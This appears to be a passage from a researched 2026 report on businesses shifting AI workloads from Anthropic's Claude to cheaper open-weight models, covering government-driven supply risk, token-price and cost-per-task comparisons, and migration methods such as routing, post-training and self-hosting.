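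Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defence startups, said ten of the firm's portfolio companies had backed off using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. He explained that they were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements", according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Reuters expected Lockheed Martin to remove Claude as well. Lockheed said the effect would be minimal because it did not depend on any one AI vendor.

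These companies left because their biggest customer told them to. Harstrick didn't say they had lost confidence in Claude or in Anthropic. But they would look the same in usage figures as companies that left out of distrust, so any count of the customers Anthropic lost in 2026 has to take them into account.

The orders may also explain the unconfirmed Reddit post about a government order to stop using Claude. Contractors did receive such instructions, so the post may describe a real one. If so, it is evidence of the Pentagon's rules rather than of a backlash in Silicon Valley.

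On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day deadline, ending September 2, for removing Anthropic's products. The federal appeals court in Washington did not uphold the designation until September 25, by two votes to one, so contractors could not safely have waited for its ruling. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the ruling widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of what they could use.

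Here too, the government directly disrupted customers' access to Claude. Anthropic could have prevented this by accepting the Pentagon's terms, so a contractor may reasonably count Anthropic's usage restrictions as a business risk. But those restrictions were in Anthropic's contracts, which customers could read before buying Claude.

### What contracts and second suppliers can do

A notice period helps only if it is longer than the time the customer needs to switch. Windsurf's week of notice was too short. Cursor's 76 days might be enough for a company that has already tested a replacement, but not for one that has to rewrite its product. A buyer can find out how long switching takes by moving one real task to another model and timing the work, then ask for at least that much notice. Large customers can negotiate this, but small ones usually have to accept standard terms.

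Contracts need separate clauses for price changes and takeovers. A promise to keep supplying Claude does little to protect a customer if the price can rise tenfold, and a long notice period may not apply if the contract has a separate right to cancel after a change of ownership. Contract terms do not bind the government, however. The June order took effect immediately, and no customer's contract could have kept Fable 5 running.

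A second supplier gives better protection, as long as the two are unlikely to fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company buys from two providers and each has a 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If each provider's 5% risk includes a 2% chance of a government order that covers both, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.1%, more than eight times as high.

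When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers who used it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost it too, so buying Claude through several cloud companies is no substitute for having several models. Using OpenAI as the backup protects a company against a dispute with Anthropic, but less well against an order from the US government. An open-weight model on the company's own machines is a better backup against both, although it may do the hardest tasks less well. The company also has to keep testing the backup, because software and instructions written for Claude often need changes to work reliably with another model.

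Software customers commonly protect themselves through escrow, in which a neutral company holds a copy of a program's source code and gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business or stops maintaining the product. For a closed model, the neutral company would hold the weights. A provider has little reason to agree, because a single leak could expose its most valuable asset, and most customers couldn't run a frontier model anyway. Escrow would not have helped Windsurf unless the escrow contract had also covered a supplier that was still in business but refused to sell. After the June order, releasing Fable's weights to a company with foreign employees would probably have broken the same export controls.

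The EU's Data Act gives European customers rights that make it easier to switch cloud providers. But as Constantin pointed out when OpenAI ended its contract with Cursor, those rights protect customers who choose to leave, not those whose provider drops them. Even a company that wants to leave can take only its own data, not the model, and getting another model to do the same work equally well is usually the harder part of switching.

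### Whether open weights are safer

Access to a downloaded open-weight model is much more secure. If Moonshot went bankrupt, stopped dealing with American companies or was bought by a competitor, Kimi K3 would keep running on every machine that already had a copy. The copy's behaviour stays the same until its user changes it. If a company runs the model on its own hardware, Moonshot could still launch a competing product, but it would learn nothing from the company's usage and could not raise the company's costs.

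Most startups would have to rent a model of that size from an inference provider, which can raise its prices, go out of business or mishandle data, just as a closed provider can. But other inference providers can offer the same weights, so switching between them takes far less work than moving from Claude to GPT. Competition between them also limits what each can charge.

A permanent copy doesn't guarantee access to better models later. Moonshot could keep its next model closed, or release it under a stricter licence. The old version would still work, but the best open models are already four to six months behind closed ones. A company that had to stay on the same model for a year would end up 16 to 18 months behind if closed models kept improving at the same pace. It could train the model further on its own work, which would help with familiar tasks but probably wouldn't close the general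 gap.

Legal restrictions are the largest remaining risk for Chinese models. In July, the Trump administration was considering sanctions. If these stopped Americans from paying Moonshot, they would end access to its API but might not affect copies of its models that Americans already had. A ban on business use would make it illegal for businesses to run those copies, even though nobody could delete them remotely. A defence contractor that replaced Claude with Kimi would be at particular risk, because the Pentagon had already excluded an American company under rules it normally uses against foreign ones.

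In June, the government ordered Fable 5's removal in one letter to one company. Anthropic said Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, but a letter to Moonshot could not recall the copies that other companies had downloaded. To remove that model, officials would have to act against its hosts and users. A startup that runs its own copy therefore can't lose it overnight, but it would have to comply with a ban itself and could face penalties if it didn't.

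## The price gap between Claude and open-weight models

Open-weight models cost far less per token than Claude in July 2026, but the saving on a completed task was often smaller. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, put the price of a million output tokens, which a model writes, at $50 for Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Input tokens, which a model reads, cost less. All prices in the table are per million tokens.

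| Model in July | Input price | Output price | Latest output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $40 (Fable 5.2) |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | $15 (K3) |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $4.40 (GLM-5.3) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 | $3.96 at peak hours, $1.98 off-peak |

The newest version of Fable now costs $8 for input and $40 for output, a fifth less than before, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. DeepSeek more than quadrupled its peak prices on August 16, according to Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). Z.ai kept its prices the same when it replaced GLM-5.2, according to Franzen's *Z.ai prices GLM-5.3 API access*. In July, Fable's output price was about 57 times V4-Pro's. It is now about 10 times as high at peak hours and 20 times as high off-peak, mostly because DeepSeek raised its prices.

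Some coverage confused tokens with words. The Next Web's headline gave $50 as the price of a million words, though the article correctly said 750,000. A million words is about 1.33 million tokens, which would have cost $67 on Fable and $1.16 on V4-Pro. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reversed the conversion, describing a token as about a word and a half instead of about three quarters of a word. A company that budgeted with that figure would underestimate its bill by half.

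### From tokens to finished work

A customer pays for tokens but wants finished work, such as a bug fix that passes review. A cheap model may need more tokens or more attempts to get there, so a fairer comparison is the cost per accepted result:

Cost per accepted result = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate + cost of checking

The token counts are for one attempt, and the success rate is the share of attempts the customer accepts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. If somebody checks every attempt, retries add checking costs too, so the customer also divides the cost of each check by the success rate. The formula assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is optimistic for hard tasks because a model that lacks the necessary skill will probably keep failing.

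Input often makes up most of an agent's bill, even though headlines quote output prices. An agent usually resends its instructions and the work so far with every request, so the model reads the same text many times. In a test Dubach describes in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, K3 read 13.64 million tokens over 115 requests and wrote only 82,307. At K3's full prices, that would cost about $42, including $1.23 for output.

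Caching reduces this cost. The provider stores its processing of text and charges less when the same text is sent again. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot charges 30 cents per million tokens for cached input on K3, 90% less than for uncached input. If 95% of the input in Dubach's test came from the cache, the bill would fall from $42 to about $7. Cached input costs less on Fable 5.2, at 20 cents per million tokens. The same test would cost about $11 on Fable 5.2, excluding any storage charge, which is 58% more than on K3, although Fable's output price is 167% higher.

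Models also differ in how many tokens they use. Fortune reported that customers had criticised Fable 5 for using so many that they ran up large bills. K3 can use even more. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task, compared with 42,000 for Moonshot's earlier K2.6. Moonshot had also raised its output price from $4 to $15 per million tokens for K3, so the price of the output for one task rose from about $0.17 to $1.80. K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

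On a broader set of tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at 94 cents for K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.80 for Opus 4.8, 32 cents for GLM-5.2 and 4 cents for V4-Pro. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives $2.75 for Fable 5, about three times K3's cost, and puts GLM-5.2 higher, at 47 cents. Sol is a closed American model, yet it cost only 10 cents more per task than K3. A customer leaving Fable 5 to save money could therefore get most of K3's saving by switching to Sol.

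### When the cheaper model costs more

Suppose one company uses AI to draft emails and another uses it for a difficult programming job. The table shows the formula's result for each at July prices, without caching. The token counts, success rates and checking costs are invented.

| | Email draft, Fable 5 | Email draft, V4-Pro | Programming job, Fable 5 | Programming job, GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
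| Input tokens per attempt | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Output tokens per attempt | 500 | 500 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Token cost per attempt | 6.5 cents | 0.2 cents | $25.00 | $6.48 |
| Checking cost per attempt | 5 cents | 5 cents | $50 | $50 |
| Success rate | 98% | 94% | 80% | 40% |
| Cost per accepted result | 11.7 cents | 5.6 cents | $93.75 | $141.20 |

DeepSeek is cheaper for the emails, even though it fails three times as often. The saving is only about half, because reading a draft takes the same few seconds whichever model wrote it. But for a company like Lindy, which sells the assistant to customers who check the drafts themselves, the cost per accepted draft would fall by about 97%. Crivello told Ruwitch that moving to DeepSeek had saved Lindy millions of dollars.

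GLM is more expensive than Fable for the programming job, although each attempt costs about a quarter as much, because an engineer has to review two and a half attempts on average before accepting one, compared with one and a quarter for Fable. GLM would need a success rate above 60% to be cheaper. If automated tests could do the engineer's checking for almost nothing, GLM would cost $16.20 per accepted result, compared with $31.25 for Fable.

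Jon Gordner, who runs Comment.io, a startup developing a shared document editor for programmers and AI agents, told Ruwitch that saving a few dollars with a cheaper model was not worth "two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes". He subscribed to Anthropic and OpenAI services, which he believed both companies sold at a steep discount to win customers. He expected to look at Chinese models once the discounts ended.

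### Splitting a job between models

A company can also split a job between the two kinds of model. If it needs a million output tokens and gets 80% of them from GLM-5.2 and 20% from Fable 5, it pays $3.52 for GLM's part and $10 for Fable's at July prices. The total of $13.52 is 73% less than the $50 it would pay for Fable alone.

Fable writes a fifth of the output here but accounts for 74% of the bill. Replacing GLM with the even cheaper V4-Pro would save only another $2.82, while halving Fable's share would save $4.56. Mistakes by GLM would quickly reduce the saving. If Fable had to redo a quarter of GLM's work, the total would rise to $23.52, 53% less than using Fable alone.

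In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin says Cursor tested this kind of split by asking groups of AI agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. (The Next Web described the task as building a web browser, which was an earlier Cursor project.) Planner agents divided up the work and worker agents wrote the code. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code or internet access. Cursor graded the result on millions of database queries that the agents had not seen.

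The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each combination:

| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

The first three combinations and GPT-5.5 eventually passed every test. Cursor informally graded the runs that used Opus or Fable alone, so their costs are easier to compare than their quality.

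The cheapest run still used Claude Opus for planning, which cost about $928, more than two thirds of the bill. Composer's workers cost the other $411. The run cost 87% less than GPT-5.5 and 74% less than using Opus for everything, which is the relevant comparison for an Anthropic customer. Switching from Opus alone to this combination would still have cut Anthropic's revenue from the job by more than four fifths.

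Price per token explains only part of the saving over GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's figures, the GPT-5.5 run cost 7.9 times as much as the Opus and Composer run in total but only about 1.4 times as much per token, because it used 14.7 billion tokens rather than 2.6 billion. The Decoder nevertheless attributed the difference in worker costs almost entirely to pricing. The GPT-5.5 run may have used more tokens because Opus wrote clearer plans, or by chance, since Cursor apparently tried each combination only once.

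Fable's results also show that it is hard to predict a bill from per-token prices. Planning with Fable cost slightly less than planning with Opus, even though Fable's price per token is about twice as high, because Fable used fewer tokens. But the workers that followed its plans used several times as many, so the whole run cost more. Cursor has an interest in these results because it sells Composer, and its owner SpaceX makes Grok. Cursor paired Composer only with Claude planners, so the results don't show whether another company's model could have planned the work as well for less.

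### How far behind the cheaper models are

Whether a cheap model can replace Claude depends on the task. According to Dubach, K3 ranked first in mid-July on Code Arena, a public leaderboard for generated web interfaces. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many other tests. A customer could therefore reasonably choose K3 to save money on ordinary programming and office work.

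Kimi K3 was much further behind the best American models on hacking, which requires a long chain of difficult steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In one, each model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

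In the other test, the institutes asked models to write code to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average. K3 never did, although it got further on the intermediate steps than GLM-5.2.

The institutes called these results preliminary, and the tests covered only cybersecurity. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary Fable customers can't switch off the safeguards, and Fable passes many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. A security company that needs help with exploits might therefore get more from K3 than from the public version of Fable, even though the underlying Claude model is better.

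*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported the British institute's finding that open models were catching up with closed ones on cybersecurity in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the finding was inconvenient for him to publicise. Anthropic has since improved its own models. It reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1. July's comparison between K3 and Fable 5 is therefore no longer a reliable guide for a customer deciding today.

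### Why open-weight models cost less

Gordon gives several reasons for the low Chinese prices. Electricity is cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States, and new data centres face less local opposition. Chinese companies accept low profits to win customers. US export controls also forced them to get more out of weaker chips. Many can now use domestic chips as well. George Chen of the Asia Group told Gordon that one Nvidia chip costs as much as ten Chinese ones, though he did not say that the ten would do more work.

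If estimates from UBS, the Swiss bank, are right, most of the price gap comes from lower costs rather than thin margins. UBS estimated that Chinese models often sell for 10–20% of the price of foreign ones and still earn gross margins of 20–40%, according to TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026). A model that sells for 15% of a foreign model's price with a 30% margin costs 10.5% of the foreign price to serve. To earn a 70% margin, its maker would have to charge 35%, still about a third of the foreign price.

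Those costs are lower partly because the models are designed efficiently. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computing needed. DeepSeek V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token, according to Doubleword, an inference provider. Moonshot trained K3 to work with its weights stored in about half a byte each, so it needs less memory than a model of the same size at full precision.

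An inference provider has another advantage, because it can download the weights without paying for the research behind them. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Gordon that the only costs are "GPUs and energy", whereas Anthropic has to recover its research costs through its prices. Developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek still have to pay to train new open models. They cover some of this through their own APIs, but if other hosts undercut them too far, they may have less reason to keep releasing weights.

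Doubleword charges 18 cents per million output tokens for V4-Flash, while DeepSeek has charged $1.32 at peak hours since August. Doubleword mainly processes large batches of requests that can wait, and its immediate service has limited availability. Customers with such batches could avoid most of DeepSeek's price increase by running the same model on Doubleword.

DeepSeek's increase also suggests that its July prices were too low to last. The company said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably, and set lower off-peak prices to encourage customers to move work to quieter hours. Demand had probably outgrown its computing capacity. Like Anthropic, it was also raising money and preparing to sell shares, so its future investors would want to see profits. A company that moved to DeepSeek's own API because of the 87-cent price got that saving for only a few weeks or months.

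Distillation is the most disputed explanation for the price gap. If Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3, as the White House alleged, part of K3's value comes from research that Anthropic paid for. In the open-weights letter, companies defended distillation as a technique.

Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. It had been on general sale for only about 18 days before K3 came out on July 16, because Anthropic had suspended it for most of June. That is enough time to collect many answers, but developers normally build most of a large model's abilities over months of earlier training. Moonshot could, however, have used older Claude models for longer.

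The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor hacking results. Fable's safeguards keep most of its hacking knowledge out of its answers, so a model trained on those answers would learn to program better without learning much about exploits. But hacking is also harder than most programming, and GLM-5.2 was weak at it too, so the results don't settle whether K3 was trained on Fable's answers.

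Distillation would do little to explain the price of a token, because the cost of running a model depends mainly on its size and design, not on its training data. Distillation does make a model better for its price, which matters to a customer choosing between K3 and Fable. It would also reduce the research costs that Moonshot has to recover.

### Price cuts and free credits

Anthropic began to respond before the Journal's last two reports came out. It had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, but in mid-July it announced that the Max and Team Premium plans would keep it, with half the usual usage limits. Pro and Team Standard subscribers got a one-time $100 credit. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) thought the change was forced by competition, mainly from GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps to a lesser extent from K3.

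On July 24 Anthropic released Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. According to The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price*, Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on most tests of programming and office work. Anthropic itself made a more modest claim and still recommended Fable for projects that run for days. Opus 5 cost about the same as Opus 4.8, so existing Opus customers got a better model but not a lower price. Fable customers could halve their price per token by switching to Opus 5, without leaving Anthropic.

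Anthropic lowered its prices with later releases. Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, and Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, according to Sacra. Competitors were also cutting prices. Open Forum's *Will Chinese models win the AI price war?* reports that Meta priced its Muse Spark 1.1 at $4.25 per million output tokens, slightly less than GLM-5.2. OpenAI offered a cheaper version of GPT-5.6 called Luna, which cost less than K3 or GLM-5.2 for agent work but was less capable than K3.

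Besides the $1.6 million in free tokens from one vendor, Pylon received $65,000 worth from a second and $10,000 worth from a third, according to The Next Web. It also got months of unlimited free use. At Fable's July price, $1.6 million would buy 32 billion output tokens. A startup with offers like these may choose a supplier for its credits, in which case the choice is weak evidence that list prices or trust mattered. Credits can also hide the real cost of a product until they run out.

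By September, business speakers at a San Francisco conference said that open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping to control their costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, had expected American companies to respond to the competition, and told Ruwitch in July that he was therefore pessimistic about the Chinese models' prospects. Gordner had thought pressure to show a profit might instead push American prices up.

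So far Kharazian's prediction looks better, at least for Anthropic. Sonnet 5.5 now costs a third less per token than Kimi K3, for both input and output, though GLM and DeepSeek remain much cheaper. A company might still choose K3 for better results on its own tasks, for control over the weights or out of distrust of Anthropic, but not for its price per token.

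## How companies moved work to other models

The easiest way for a company to move work to a cheaper model is to change which model answers an existing product's requests. Sorting requests by difficulty or having a strong model direct cheaper ones takes more effort. Training an open-weight model further, or running one on the company's own machines, takes the most. Many companies combined these methods, and most of the companies described here kept a closed model for part of the work.

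### Changing the model behind an API

An application's request to a model contains the model's name, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and usually a list of tools, such as a function that searches a calendar. The model replies with text or with a tool call, a structured request for the application to run one of those functions. To switch models, a developer changes the name and the address that receives the request. The product keeps working if the new model follows the old instructions and fills in the tool calls correctly. New models often fail to do this because the developers spent months adjusting the instructions based on Claude's responses.

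Small differences in accuracy matter more when a model works as an agent, because each step builds on earlier results. A model that gets 99% of steps right and can't recover from errors finishes a 30-step task 74% of the time. At 97% per step, it finishes 40% of the time.

Companies test a replacement model on a set of saved tasks, which developers call evals. Škvorc, an engineer at Lindy, writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that the company used evals to compare GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The same model could score differently with different inference providers. Škvorc guessed that some providers had compressed the weights or had faults in their software. DeepSeek did best on Lindy's tasks, and the engineers then used an automated tool to revise their prompts until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched those of the old models.

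Tests on saved tasks didn't reveal every problem. Kimi K2.5 had done well in them earlier in the search, but when Lindy tried it on a small share of real usage, one user said the assistant seemed to have had "brain surgery overnight". Lindy therefore introduced DeepSeek slowly, starting with its own employees and a small percentage of customers. The company scored live answers and tracked for weeks whether people kept using the product, since someone who finds an assistant slightly worse may use it less without complaining.

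Lindy switched models because of price. Crivello called the switch "a matter of survival for the business", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*. Costs fell by about 90% on the traffic that Lindy moved. Crivello told Ruwitch that Lindy had moved all of its traffic, but Škvorc writes that Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a harder task needs it.

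Firetiger, whose agents investigate software failures, had to change its instructions more substantially. Firetiger's *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek without breaking everything* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 65% of test tasks as a direct replacement and 80% when it reasoned before answering, compared with 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One weakness was in planning how to monitor a change to a customer's code. Claude usually considered other parts of the system that depended on the changed code, while DeepSeek concentrated on the changed code itself. Firetiger added an instruction, which Claude hadn't needed, to list what the change produces and then name everything that relies on it but doesn't appear in the edited files.

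Firetiger switched because of price, and its yearly spending on the first three types of agent it moved fell 62%, from about $606,000 to $231,000. Detail also wanted lower costs and moved about 90% of its workload to GLM and its own custom models. Unblocked, which makes tools that answer programmers' questions and review their code, moved most of its traffic from Claude Opus to GLM over the summer.

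### Routing requests by difficulty

Model routing lets a company keep Claude for the work that needs it. A program called a router receives each request and chooses a model, either by fixed rules or with a small model that estimates the request's difficulty. The user gets one answer and usually can't tell which model wrote it. The main danger is that a hard request may look easy and go to a cheaper model that can't handle it. The company also has to maintain prompts and tests for every model it uses. If a conversation switches models partway through, the company loses the discount on cached input, because the second model has to process all the text again.

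AT&T, the American telecoms company, processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, said cost is a major factor at that volume, so the company moves a task to an open model if the model can do it without a clear loss of accuracy. AT&T also trains open models further on its own data, and these models match or beat closed ones on some tasks.

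After AT&T began using a router from the company LiteLLM, the cost of some advanced tasks, including coding, fell by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, presents this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, but the passage quoted there from The Information covers only some advanced tasks. An average loss of 2% could also include much larger losses on some answers. If nine tenths of the answers were as good as before, quality on the rest would have fallen by about 20%.

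In August, AT&T vice president Mark Austin said the company was assessing DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models but was not yet using any Chinese open-weight models, according to 观察者网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026). AT&T's switch is therefore not clear evidence of a move to Chinese models.

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first three months of the year. Gergely reports that the company then began testing closed and open models every week on real work, gave smaller tasks to cheaper models, and lowered the default amount of reasoning. In Uber's figures, the most expensive open-weight model cost 30 cents per code review, while closed frontier models cost between 50 cents and $2.50. Uber cut its cost per request by 34%, but its total spending stayed flat because usage kept growing.

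Other companies moved their simpler work for similar reasons. Tinder's projected AI bill for the year grew from $1 million in January to $10 million in July, so it began sending some users' requests to open-weight models, according to 机器之心. DoorDash gives Kimi what its technology chief, Andy Fang, calls "lower-level work", because he finds the quality better and the cost lower. Coinbase steered its staff towards Kimi and GLM. The Next Web says this halved Coinbase's AI spending, while The Information reports that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said spending had stayed flat as usage rose. Either way, Coinbase was paying less for each piece of work.

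### Using a strong model to direct cheaper ones

A company can also split a single job between a planner and workers, as Cursor did in its SQLite test, and may add another model to check the results. The plan has to contain everything the workers need, because a worker that is given only its own task can't easily detect a wrong assumption in the plan. If the planner gets the goal wrong, the workers can complete every task correctly and still produce the wrong result.

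Telnyx rebuilt its system this way after Anthropic's subscription rule made its agents much more expensive to run. By late July it had 1,400 agents running on Z.ai models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Fable planned the work, open-weight models carried it out, and OpenAI's Sol reviewed it. A reviewing model from a different company is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes, though Telnyx now depends on two closed suppliers. If Fable became unavailable again, Telnyx could probably use Sol as a temporary planner, which would be much easier than replacing the model behind all 1,400 agents.

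Telnyx said it switched because of cost, but it also has a product to sell. In June, it announced that it was running GLM-5.2 on its own chips and offering other companies access to the model (Telnyx, 2026).

Harvey tried the reverse arrangement. It trained GLM-5.2 for legal work and let it call Fable 5 when a task looked hard, so Harvey paid for the more expensive model only on those tasks. This works only if the cheaper model can detect when it needs help, because it won't call Fable 5 when it is confident in a wrong answer.

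### Post-training an open-weight model

Post-training changes the model itself. A company supplies practice tasks and a way to score the answers and gets back a version of the model that does better on that kind of work. The company then has to maintain that version and repeat at least some of the training when a better base model comes out.

Harvey had an urgent financial reason to try this. Customers used its AI agents much more after an update in March 2026, and its token use rose twentyfold during the year. The extra usage pushed its gross margin down to minus 50% by June, according to the Bloomberg report that Constantin summarises. By August it was processing 13 trillion tokens a month, according to 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026). At that volume, each $1 increase in the average price per million tokens adds $13 million to the monthly bill. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house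 model for legal work is here* puts Harvey's revenue at more than $350 million a year, or about $29 million a month.

Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra also saw the company's suppliers as future competitors, according to 新智元. OpenAI, one of Harvey's investors, had hired Jason Boehmig, the founder of the contract-software company Ironclad, to lead its legal business, and Anthropic had released its own legal tools. With its own model, Harvey could also negotiate API prices from a stronger position, according to the article.

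On August 20 Harvey introduced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it had post-trained with Fireworks. The training used about 1,750 invented legal assignments. Each contained a short request like one from a law firm partner, a set of documents, and a checklist of points that good work should cover. The checklists averaged 50 points. Lawyers helped create and check the material. Harvey says it used no customer data.

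The model attempted each assignment eight times, and Kimi K2.6 graded the results against the checklist. The training software then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

Advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ spread of the group's scores

Suppose a group of attempts averages 50 points with a spread of 10. An attempt that scores 70 has an advantage of 2, so the software makes similar choices more likely. An attempt that scores 40 has an advantage of −1, so the software makes its choices less likely. Harvey also rewarded attempts that used fewer tokens to reach the same quality.

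Harvey adapted K3 using LoRA, a technique that trains a much smaller set of numbers to adjust the model's calculations instead of changing all 2.8 trillion of its parameters. Training used about 150 Nvidia chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, the chips would have cost about $1.1 million, not counting the lawyers, the researchers and any failed experiments. That is small compared with the bill for 13 trillion tokens a month.

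Harvey tested Tenet on its own Legal Agent Benchmark, where a model passes a task only if its work meets every point on the checklist. Tenet passed 19.7% of tasks that Harvey had kept out of training, compared with 10.8% for the original K3, according to Fireworks AI. The cost per attempt rose from $5.62 to $5.92, but the higher pass rate cut the cost per passed task from about $52 to $30. Tenet still failed about four tasks in five, so a lawyer would have to check all of its work.

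Some of the other results are less impressive than they first appear. Harvey reported that Tenet was the best model on a separate set of contract tasks, scoring 11.3% compared with 9.3% for K3. That set has 50 tasks, so the difference is one task. On a corporate-law test by the AI training-data company Mercor, Tenet scored 74% and K3's published score was 58.8%. But K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it inside its own software, so more than half of the improvement came from the software rather than from training.

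Harvey got a larger saving on a narrower job by training GLM-5.2 to fill in tables from thousands of documents, with citations. The trained model scored 3.6 points higher on answer quality than the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of their cost per table cell.

By September Harvey's gross margin was positive again. Constantin says this followed Tenet's launch and "other changes to how it uses AI". Tenet may have contributed little, because Harvey had released it only a month earlier, as a research preview, and was still working to add its trained models to its product. Sending more requests to existing cheap models could have cut costs sooner, but Harvey declined to comment on its finances.

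Harvey also continued to use Claude. At an investor forum, Anthropic showed a slide about startups that build their own models and reminded investors that Harvey still needed Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic had a clear interest in saying this, but it is consistent with Pereyra's description of Harvey's suppliers: "We work with all of them."

A custom model can quickly lose its advantage. In 2025 several general models outperformed Harvey's original system on specific legal tasks, according to Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI*. Harvey then planned to fine-tune other companies' best models instead of building its own. Tenet could fall behind in the same way, though Harvey could reuse the assignments and checklists to train a successor.

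K3's licence is another risk. It allows modified versions, but a company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months. Harvey earns far more than that, so it would need an agreement if selling legal software built on K3 counts as selling access to the model.

Cursor, Decagon and Pinterest also use their own models for some work. Cursor said Composer 2 matched leading American models at a lower cost, and only later disclosed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Decagon, which sells AI agents for customer service, sends 80% of customers' queries to its own models. Constantin presents this as part of the effort to reduce model costs but doesn't quote Decagon on why it does so.

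Pinterest post-trains open models on its own data. Its chief executive, William Ready, said these models performed better for its purposes than closed models and cost less than 8% as much per transaction. Pinterest's data on what people save and search for probably helps, and a startup with few users would have less to train on.

### Hosting the model

A company that hosts a model installs the weights on machines it owns or rents, and its applications send requests there. It controls the data, the model version and the schedule for updates. It also has to do all the work of an inference provider, including repairing failures, adding capacity for busy periods and keeping the software secure. A server that works 99% of the time is down for about seven hours a month, so a product that customers rely on needs at least one spare server.

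Digital Realty, which operates data centres, runs open-weight models on private infrastructure for its internal chat system. It chooses between open and closed models based on how sensitive the task is, and keeps some company data on the private system. Scott Wallace, who directs its solutions architecture, gave security and data sovereignty (control over where data goes and who can use it) as reasons, according to 机器之心. He said customer data does not go to outside frontier models.

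Atalan, a specialist, made a similar argument about data to Fortune (2026) and said the chips, memory and storage might cost, for example, $30,000. That could buy enough hardware for a small model, but Kimi K3 needs at least 18 high-end chips just to hold its weights.

Hosting a model saves money only if the servers stay busy, because they cost nearly as much when idle. Suppose a server costs $40 an hour and can generate 20 million tokens an hour. At full use, a million tokens cost $2. If the company uses only a tenth of that capacity, a million tokens cost $20, and an inference provider would probably be cheaper. Telnyx can fill its spare capacity by selling access to GLM-5.2, but most companies don't sell access to models.

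### The reasons companies gave

Fourteen of these companies gave a reason for using the new models, or said what they gained from them:

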